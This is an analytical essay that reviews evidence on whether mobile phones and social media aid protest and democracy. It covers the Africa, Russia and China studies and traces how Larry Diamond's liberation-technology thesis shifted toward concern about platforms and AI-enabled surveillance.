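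Facebook had little to do with what happened after Mubarak fell. Power passed to the army, which had long kept him in office. Lynch thought movements that organise through social media were good at drawing crowds but poorly equipped to negotiate a transition or govern, since they seldom turn into lasting parties. The Muslim Brotherhood did have an organisation, and its candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won the 2012 presidential election. On 3 July 2013, after huge protests against Morsi, the army removed him, and Egypt was back under military-backed rule within two and a half years of Mubarak's fall. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who led the takeover, has been president since 2014.

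### Mobile phones in Africa

It's impossible to tell from a single uprising what would have happened without the phones. Economists have tried to get round this by comparing many places, including places where nobody protested, which Diamond's list of successful mobilisations left out. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), which borrowed Diamond's title, Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei matched maps of mobile phone coverage for the whole of Africa from 1998 to 2012 with the locations of protests, taken mainly from news agency reports.

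Phone companies put up masts first in places like cities, where people may protest more anyway. Manacorda and Tesei therefore compared areas with more and less lightning. Storms damage phone equipment, so areas with more lightning got coverage more slowly, for reasons unrelated to politics. If those areas also had fewer protests, the slower spread of phones is a likely explanation. As a check, they looked at periods before mobile phones arrived and found no link between lightning and protest.

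In "Liberation Technology: Mobile Phones and Political Mobilization in Africa" (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found that mobile phones increased protest only during economic downturns. When growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per head rose by 8 to 23% more in areas with full mobile coverage than in areas with none, depending on which protest data they used. The effect was stronger in non-democratic countries and where the government controlled the traditional media, which are the settings Diamond wrote about.

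Manacorda and Tesei got similar results from surveys that asked Africans whether they had protested, which suggests that phones did more than help news of protests reach journalists. About half of the effect seemed to come from people learning more, and half from people knowing that others would join in. Their study is the best support there is for Diamond's claim about protest, but it supports a narrower version, in which phones helped people act on grievances they already had.

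The study's main limit is that its data stop before most Africans had mobile internet. The phones it covers were mostly for calls and text messages, as in Manila in 2001.

### VK in Russia

*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) is the best-known study of social media's role in protest. It covers VK, Russia's dominant social network, and the protests that followed fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary election. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 and first opened it to his fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University. They invited friends and relatives at home, so VK spread earlier in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years. Five years later, those cities still had more VK users. Cities that had sent students a few years earlier or later did not have this advantage, which suggests that any difference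 in protest came from VK and not simply from having ambitious young people.

According to the study, 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest there by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use in 2011 did not predict protests in the same cities before VK existed.

The study found that cities with more VK users gave the government more votes, and that political content on VK was on average neutral or favourable to it. VK seems to have helped people who were already angry to coordinate, rather than turning more people against the government. In line with this, there were fewer protests in cities where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both. These findings support Diamond's account of mobilisation, but in Russia the social network did not work as the independent source of news that Malaysiakini had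 been in Malaysia.

These estimates should be treated with caution. In an *Online Corrigendum* (2023), Enikolopov and colleagues reported that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of their 625 cities, and so wrong distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the right distances, the student numbers no longer predicted VK use to any useful degree, and the main estimates became meaningless. They attribute this to the near-perfect correlation (0.98) between the two corrected distances, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically. When they used driving distances instead, or only one of the two distances, the student numbers predicted VK use again, and they say that all of their conclusions hold.

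This explanation is plausible, especially since cities with more students from Durov's years had more protests even in the version that failed. But the researchers chose the new measure after seeing the old one fail, so I trust the direction of the effect more than the 4.6 points or the 19%.

The protests in Russia did not remove anyone from power, and Vladimir Putin won the presidency again in March 2012. Enikolopov and colleagues point out that the protests surprised the government, and that a government that expects more protests can censor calls to gather or flood social media with its own messages.

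### Uncensored internet in China

Diamond wanted rich democracies to fund circumvention tools, while Morozov doubted that young Chinese would use an open connection for politics. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* by giving university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. The experiment had 1,800 participants, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*.

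Morozov was right about access, which alone did not lead students to look up politically sensitive information. But when Chen and Yang gave students both access and a temporary incentive to read blocked news, many kept reading after the incentive ended. So the students' lack of interest could change, and censorship may have helped cause it, since it is hard for people to want news they have never seen.

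Reading uncensored material online changed students' knowledge, views and plans, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. The newly exposed students were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, more pessimistic about China's economy and government, and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad.

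That last figure is a reason for caution about the optimists' view, because people who plan to leave a country may be less likely to try to change it. The students also passed little of what they learned on to others. Chen and Yang calculate that China's censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens got free access. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look." Circumvention tools can still be useful, but handing them out is easier than getting people to look for censored information. The findings are limited because the experiment covered only students in Beijing and measured what they knew and intended, not whether they ever took a political risk.

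### From protest to democracy

None of these studies tests whether a country becomes democratic. Hussain and Howard (2016), in *Democracy’s Fourth Wave?*, compared 22 Arab countries to find which combinations of conditions were associated with fragile governments and successful uprisings. Mobile phone use was repeatedly among these conditions, alongside political and economic ones. Internet use mattered less consistently.

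With 22 countries and many possible combinations, this method can suggest explanations but hardly test them. Hussain and Howard themselves mention the United Arab Emirates, which was among the best-connected countries in the region but had almost no protest. A larger problem is that they judged success in 2012, when their leading cases, Egypt and Tunisia, had held elections and were drafting new constitutions. Both countries have since returned to authoritarian rule, so the comparison may explain why rulers fell in 2011 but not why democracy lasts.

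Espen Geelmuyden Rød and Nils Weidmann studied autocracies around the world in *Empowering Activists or Autocrats?* (2015). They found that internet growth had no effect on movement towards democracy in the internet's first two decades. They also found that the governments most determined to prevent an independent public sphere were more likely to expand the internet, which fits MacKinnon's account of China. Because the study compares whole countries, it can easily miss effects that Manacorda and Tesei could see by comparing districts. The period it covers also mostly predates smartphones. The two studies' results are compatible, because phones can make protest more likely in a recession even if most protests fail to change the political system.

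### Diamond's cases since 2010

Eight years after Diamond's essay, Malaysia had the breakthrough he had thought might be close. On 9 May 2018 Barisan Nasional lost a national election for the first time since independence. The opposition campaigned on the scandal around 1MDB, a state investment fund from which billions of dollars had disappeared. Online outlets, including Malaysiakini, had covered the scandal much more freely than newspapers close to the government. But the opposition's leader, Mahathir Mohamad, was a former prime minister who had broken with the ruling party. That split was the kind of political cause Diamond had expected, and it probably mattered at least as much as the online coverage.

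The new government collapsed in early 2020 after defections. A year later Malaysia's highest court fined Malaysiakini 500,000 ringgit for contempt over readers' comments on an article. Readers donated the money within hours. Anwar Ibrahim, the opposition leader whom a newspaper had once cropped out of a photograph, became prime minister in November 2022, with Barisan Nasional as a partner. Of Diamond's cases, Malaysia has turned out best for his argument, and it is also the one where the government had left the internet relatively free.

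In China, the pessimists have been right about Xu Zhiyong, the lawyer whose organisation the authorities closed in 2009. He then founded a loose movement of citizens who met over dinner and campaigned against corruption. In January 2014 a court sentenced him to four years in prison. Police detained him again in February 2020, after he called on Xi Jinping to resign, and in April 2023 a court gave him fourteen years for subversion. The distinction between voice and exit predicts this fairly well. The government had tolerated complaints about detention centres, but not an independent network of citizens or a demand that its leader resign.

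Diamond's prediction that Iranians' new capacity to mobilise would "eventually bring down autocracy in Iran" has not come true. Tufekci and Wilson write that activists across the Arab world learned from the 2009 movement how social media could spread news. But the Iranian government got better at restricting internet access. In 2009 it slowed the internet. In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, it disconnected nearly the whole country for about a week, while a domestic network kept some local services running. It blocked Instagram and WhatsApp in 2022, when the death of Mahsa Amini in the custody of the morality police set off months of protest. In January 2026 it imposed another near-total shutdown during nationwide protests, and security forces killed thousands of people.

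Iranians came out to protest despite these shutdowns, as Egyptians had during theirs. But the shutdowns make it harder for people to coordinate and to show the world what the security forces are doing, which Diamond had found to be the most effective use of the technology in 2009.

Tunisia returned to authoritarian rule later than Egypt did. It held several free elections and adopted a democratic constitution in 2014. On 25 July 2021 President Kais Saied, elected two years earlier, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. In 2022 he introduced a new constitution that gave him far more power, and he issued a decree that punishes "false news" online with up to five years in prison. In October 2024 he won re-election with about 90% of the vote, with most of his serious rivals in jail or barred from running. Tunisians had kept most of their access to phones and Facebook, but many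 had lost faith in the parties and in an economy that had not improved, and crowds cheered the suspension of parliament in 2021.

### Bangladesh, Nepal and the spread of digital repression

Young protesters have since removed two more governments. In July 2024 students in Bangladesh protested against a quota system for government jobs. Sheikh Hasina's government cut the internet for days and its forces killed hundreds of people, but the protests grew, and she fled the country on 5 August. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms while young people were using them to mock the wealth of politicians' children. Crowds protested on 8 September, police shot at them, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day. Protesters then debated on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, who should lead an interim government.

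Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, cite both countries as evidence that people can still use smartphones and social media against nepotism. In Nepal, the ban was one of the grievances. People use these platforms for family, work and amusement, so a government that blocks them annoys many who had taken no interest in politics. That is one reason the Chinese officials MacKinnon describes prefer to let people talk and delete selectively. Both countries held elections early in 2026, but it is much too early to say whether they will fare better than Egypt and Tunisia, which also held elections soon after their uprisings.

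The same Carnegie report gives figures on digital repression, the use of surveillance, censorship, shutdowns and online manipulation against opponents. The average score across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and the number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. The second figure is hard to interpret because the mean itself moved. The rise in the average is more informative, though the size of a 0.04 change is hard to judge without knowing the index well. Scores rose in already repressive states such as China, Russia and Myanmar, and in some countries where they had been low, including the United States, Argentina and Italy. Feldstein and Joshi attribute much of the increase to cheaper AI, which is plausible but can't be established from these figures alone.

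Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* similarly found that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row. Conditions worsened in 28 of 72 countries and improved in 17. Bangladesh improved the most, following Hasina's fall, and Kenya declined the most. Young Kenyans had organised online against a tax bill in June 2024, and the authorities responded by disrupting the internet for several hours and arresting hundreds of people. President William Ruto dropped the bill and stayed in office.

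## 2015 to 2026: how Diamond revised the thesis

Diamond has never withdrawn his claim that phones and networks help citizens organise. But in the decade after 2015, he came to think that social media also damages democracies from within and that the companies running it profit from the damage.

### 2015: liberation technology, blunted

Billions of people had gained internet access by 2015, yet the world had about as many democracies as in 2000. Carothers (2015) asked six experts to explain this in *Why Technology Hasn’t Delivered More Democracy*, a symposium in Foreign Policy.

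Diamond still listed "liberation technologies", especially mobile phones, among the forces that help democracy, along with economic development and the growth of civil society. But he thought other forces were reducing their effect. China, Russia and Iran had become more powerful, the established democracies had lost some of their resolve, and the "war on terror" had weakened the pressure for human rights in important regions. Autocrats had also become much better at monitoring and blocking digital tools, and were sharing their methods.

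Diamond took online hatred more seriously than he had in 2010. He wrote that social media could spread rumours and ethnic slurs, and recalled the role of "hate radio" in the Rwandan genocide. He also thought social media was polarising politics in countries such as Thailand, which is dangerous where rival camps don't agree on the rules of democracy.

The argument that stronger forces blunted the good effects of digital tools is plausible but hard to test, because a good effect that other forces cancel out looks the same as no effect. Rød and Weidmann found that internet growth had not moved autocracies towards democracy, which is compatible with either explanation.

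Diane de Gramont, another contributor to Carothers's symposium, made a more awkward point for Diamond. New democracies need strong parties, but politicians who can reach voters directly online need a party organisation less. If she is right, the technology itself partly undermines its benefits for democracy. Rakesh Rajani founded Twaweza, an East African organisation, in 2009, partly because he expected communication technology to be "deeply democratizing". After six years of trial and error, he concluded that technology does little for people who are afraid of being beaten.

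### 2019: the companies and their business model

Diamond's tone was much darker in January 2019, when he wrote in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (Diamond, 2019) that views of a new technology had rarely swung so quickly "from optimism (if not euphoria) to pessimism (if not despair)". The five-page essay introduced a set of articles on digital repression, listed in the National Endowment for Democracy's *How are new digital technologies transforming the arsenal of authoritarianism* (2019). In one of them, Xiao Qiang, who had been the more hopeful of the two writers on China in the 2012 book, described how the Chinese authorities were using big data and artificial intelligence to monitor the population.

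Diamond now objected to how social media companies make money. They collect personal data to sell targeted advertising, and the longer people stay on a platform, the more advertisements they see. *To free or not to free?* (Figueredo Rodríquez, 2022) identifies three methods that Diamond says companies use to keep people there. Algorithms select what each user sees, which can leave people among others who agree with them. Rewards arrive unpredictably, so users keep checking for them. The platforms also supply a flow of posts that shock, infuriate or amuse. Diamond concluded that "what is good for digital business is not necessarily good for democracy". In a June 2019 interview with Time, published as *‘It’s a Dark Period.’* (Vick, 2019), he said that the companies' incentive was "to perpetuate outrage". His criticism was an answer to Mejias's 2012 question about what the companies' ordinary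 business does to their users.

According to Democracy Digest's *‘Postmodern totalitarianism’?*, Diamond described three harms to democracies. People gather in echo chambers. Anyone can publish, with no editor to stop hateful language or outrageous lies. And organised groups manipulate what people see, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did during elections in the United States and Europe. In 2010, Diamond had welcomed the ability of ordinary people to publish, writing that Twitter users could act as journalists.

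Wael Ghonim, whose Facebook page helped start Egypt's uprising, provides the best evidence for this objection. *How liberating is liberation technology?* (Angus, 2023) reports that after Mubarak fell, rival groups learned that Facebook's algorithms favoured sensational posts. Ghonim found hundreds of posts with invented quotations from him, which stirred up anger against him and his followers. In 2018 he said he had been "extremely naïve" to think of such platforms as liberating tools.

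The evidence on echo chambers is more mixed, and Diamond acknowledged that social scientists disagree about whether politics is more polarised online than offline. Angus describes a 2015 study by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic of more than 10 million Facebook users who had stated their politics. About 20% of their friendships crossed the political divide. Stories from the other side made up about 24% of the serious news shared by liberals' friends and 35% of that shared by conservatives' friends. After the algorithm had ranked the news, such stories made up about 21% of what liberals clicked on and 30% of what conservatives did. So users' choice of friends mattered more than the algorithm, although the three researchers worked for Facebook, which stood to benefit from that finding.

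In a 2018 experiment that Angus also describes, Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted 24 messages a day from the other political side. After a month the Republicans had become more conservative, while the Democrats had hardly changed. Breaking up echo chambers may therefore do little good. But neither study tested Diamond's stronger point, that companies earn more when people are angry.

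### China and postmodern totalitarianism

Diamond uses the term "postmodern totalitarianism" for the pervasive digital surveillance and social control he saw emerging in China. The Benton Institute's *China's Surveillance State Should Scare Everyone* summarises a commentary in which he describes how the state would use artificial intelligence to build a detailed profile of every citizen, follow people's movements through a huge network of cameras, and encourage good behaviour with a "citizen score". In the 2019 essay he added that officials would search people's digital records for signs of "political and social reliability".

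In 2010, one of Diamond's main reasons for hope was that China's internet police could not read everything people wrote. AI weakens that reason because software can go through far more messages than the police can.

The citizen score has turned out to be his weakest example. China has not introduced a national score that covers everyone. It has blacklists, notably of people who defy court judgments, and some cities have run their own points schemes. Xinjiang is a much better example. The authorities there combined cameras, phone checks and police databases to pick out people for investigation, and detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims.

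Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that prediction will always be a weak point for authoritarian governments. A system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for calling someone risky. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who may turn against the government, while a high one lets real opponents escape. The problem is worse when opponents are rare. Suppose a city of 10 million people has 1,000 secret organisers, and a system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian think this is why China's government tightens control and then suddenly loosens it, as when it relaxed its "zero covid" rules in December 2022 after nationwide protests.

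The covid example is not very convincing, because lockdowns confined whole neighbourhoods and did not depend on predicting who would cause trouble. Better AI can also reduce both kinds of error, though some trade-off between them always remains. And a government willing to detain innocent people on a large scale, as in Xinjiang, can set the threshold low. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that surveillance helps rulers identify opponents and discourages people from speaking, at least in the short run. They want activists to show people how often the systems fail, so that fewer are intimidated. That is good advice, but Diamond's warning never depended on accurate prediction, since people who believe the state is watching them may keep quiet even if its predictions are often wrong.

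### From *Ill Winds* to the age limit

According to its publisher, *Ill Winds* (Diamond, 2019) offers ways to "make the internet safe for liberal democracy", but technology is only one of its subjects. Diamond also wanted to attack the corruption that sustains dictatorships, reduce the influence of money in American politics and make every vote count. Six months later, *Breaking Out of the Democratic Slump* (Diamond, 2020) drew on the book for proposals such as protecting voter registration from foreign hackers, sanctioning officials who abuse human rights and banning anonymous shell companies.

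By then he attributed democracy's decline to many causes, including populist leaders, the Iraq war, the 2008 financial crisis and the growing influence of China and Russia. He counted social media among them, writing that people had first seen it as "liberating tools" but that it had increasingly fanned grievances and deepened polarisation. He also declined to call Malaysia even an electoral democracy after the opposition won in 2018, because its politics had not changed enough. By his own standard, the breakthrough he had thought possible there in 2010 was still incomplete.

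Diamond (2021) looked back on the thesis most directly in *Rebooting Democracy*, a review of a book by Ronald Deibert, one of his critics in the original debate. He recalled writing a decade earlier that social media "were mainly viewed" as liberation technology, and said that they now increasingly helped despots. This makes the 2010 essay sound simpler than it was, since he had warned about despots at the time. It also attributes to people in general a hope that he himself had argued for.

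The review gives an example of a phone being used against its owner. Omar Abdulaziz, a young Saudi dissident with a large following on YouTube and Twitter, was planning an online campaign with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group let Saudi security officials follow Abdulaziz's movements and read what the two men said about the crown prince. Saudi agents later murdered Khashoggi.

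Diamond endorsed Deibert's call for laws to limit what companies and governments may do with personal data, but he called the plan "partial" and wanted to challenge the companies' market dominance as well. He admitted this would be hard while they were competing with state-backed Chinese rivals. He was less careful about how the companies make money, writing that they do not depend primarily on selling advertisements. Facebook does depend on advertisements and uses personal data to decide which ones to show, as its terms of service explain.

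In a 2025 interview with the Hoover Institution, where he is a senior fellow, Diamond said that no child should have a social media account or an ordinary smartphone before "at least age sixteen". He thought constant use was making students less willing to read, and "wiring us to be polarized, intolerant" and unable to talk across differences. He added that adults had let their own behaviour get worse.

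An age limit may be good for children, but it is an indirect remedy for polarisation among voters, and Diamond gave no evidence that it would work. Platforms may also need to check who their users are to keep children out, which could create a problem Diamond recognised in 2010, when he criticised China for making people register their real names before they could blog or comment. He did not say whether parents, companies or the state should enforce the limit. For American politics he proposed two more direct remedies, ranked-choice voting and an end to party primaries, which he expects to favour moderate candidates.

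Artificial intelligence comes up in the Hoover interview only as a subject for public discussion. A Stanford laboratory brings together people, many of them young, to consider evidence and debate policy, including policy on AI.

### Sober or naïve?

Much of the 2019 warning was already in the 2010 essay. Diamond had described China's control of the internet as "quasi-Orwellian" and reported that China, Belarus and Iran were sharing their techniques. He had pointed out that totalitarian governments once took over radio and television, and that authoritarian states could do the same with digital technology. He had also mentioned echo chambers, though he ranked them well below censorship. He had not discussed technology companies as a political force with interests of their own, the profit they could make from outrage, or the use of AI to watch a whole population.

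Angus calls the 2010 essay "seminal and sober" in the abstract of his chapter, but in the text he calls its framing "strikingly naïve". Diamond was sober about governments, since he expected them to fight back and described many of their methods. But Angus is fair to call it naïve to picture a contest between democrats and autocrats that leaves out the platforms. Deibert and Rohozinski pointed out in the same year that private companies owned most of the network, so this criticism isn't only hindsight. It was harder to foresee that platforms would profit from outrage, and Deibert and Rohozinski did not make much of that either.

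Diamond never said that liberation technology would open the doors of freedom "against all other forces", as Angus puts it, so Angus goes too far when he calls the vision "utopian" on that basis. Angus cites Freedom House's finding that democracy scores fell in 18 of 29 countries in Europe and Eurasia between 2017 and 2021 and rose in only six, but concedes that there could be any number of reasons for this.

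Diamond's belief that political organisation and strategy decide the outcome changed less than any other part of the thesis. In 2019 Turkey's opposition won the mayoral elections in Istanbul and Ankara, although President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government had been tightening its hold for years. Diamond credited a campaign that reached out to religious voters and concentrated on the economy, and he did not mention phones or social media.
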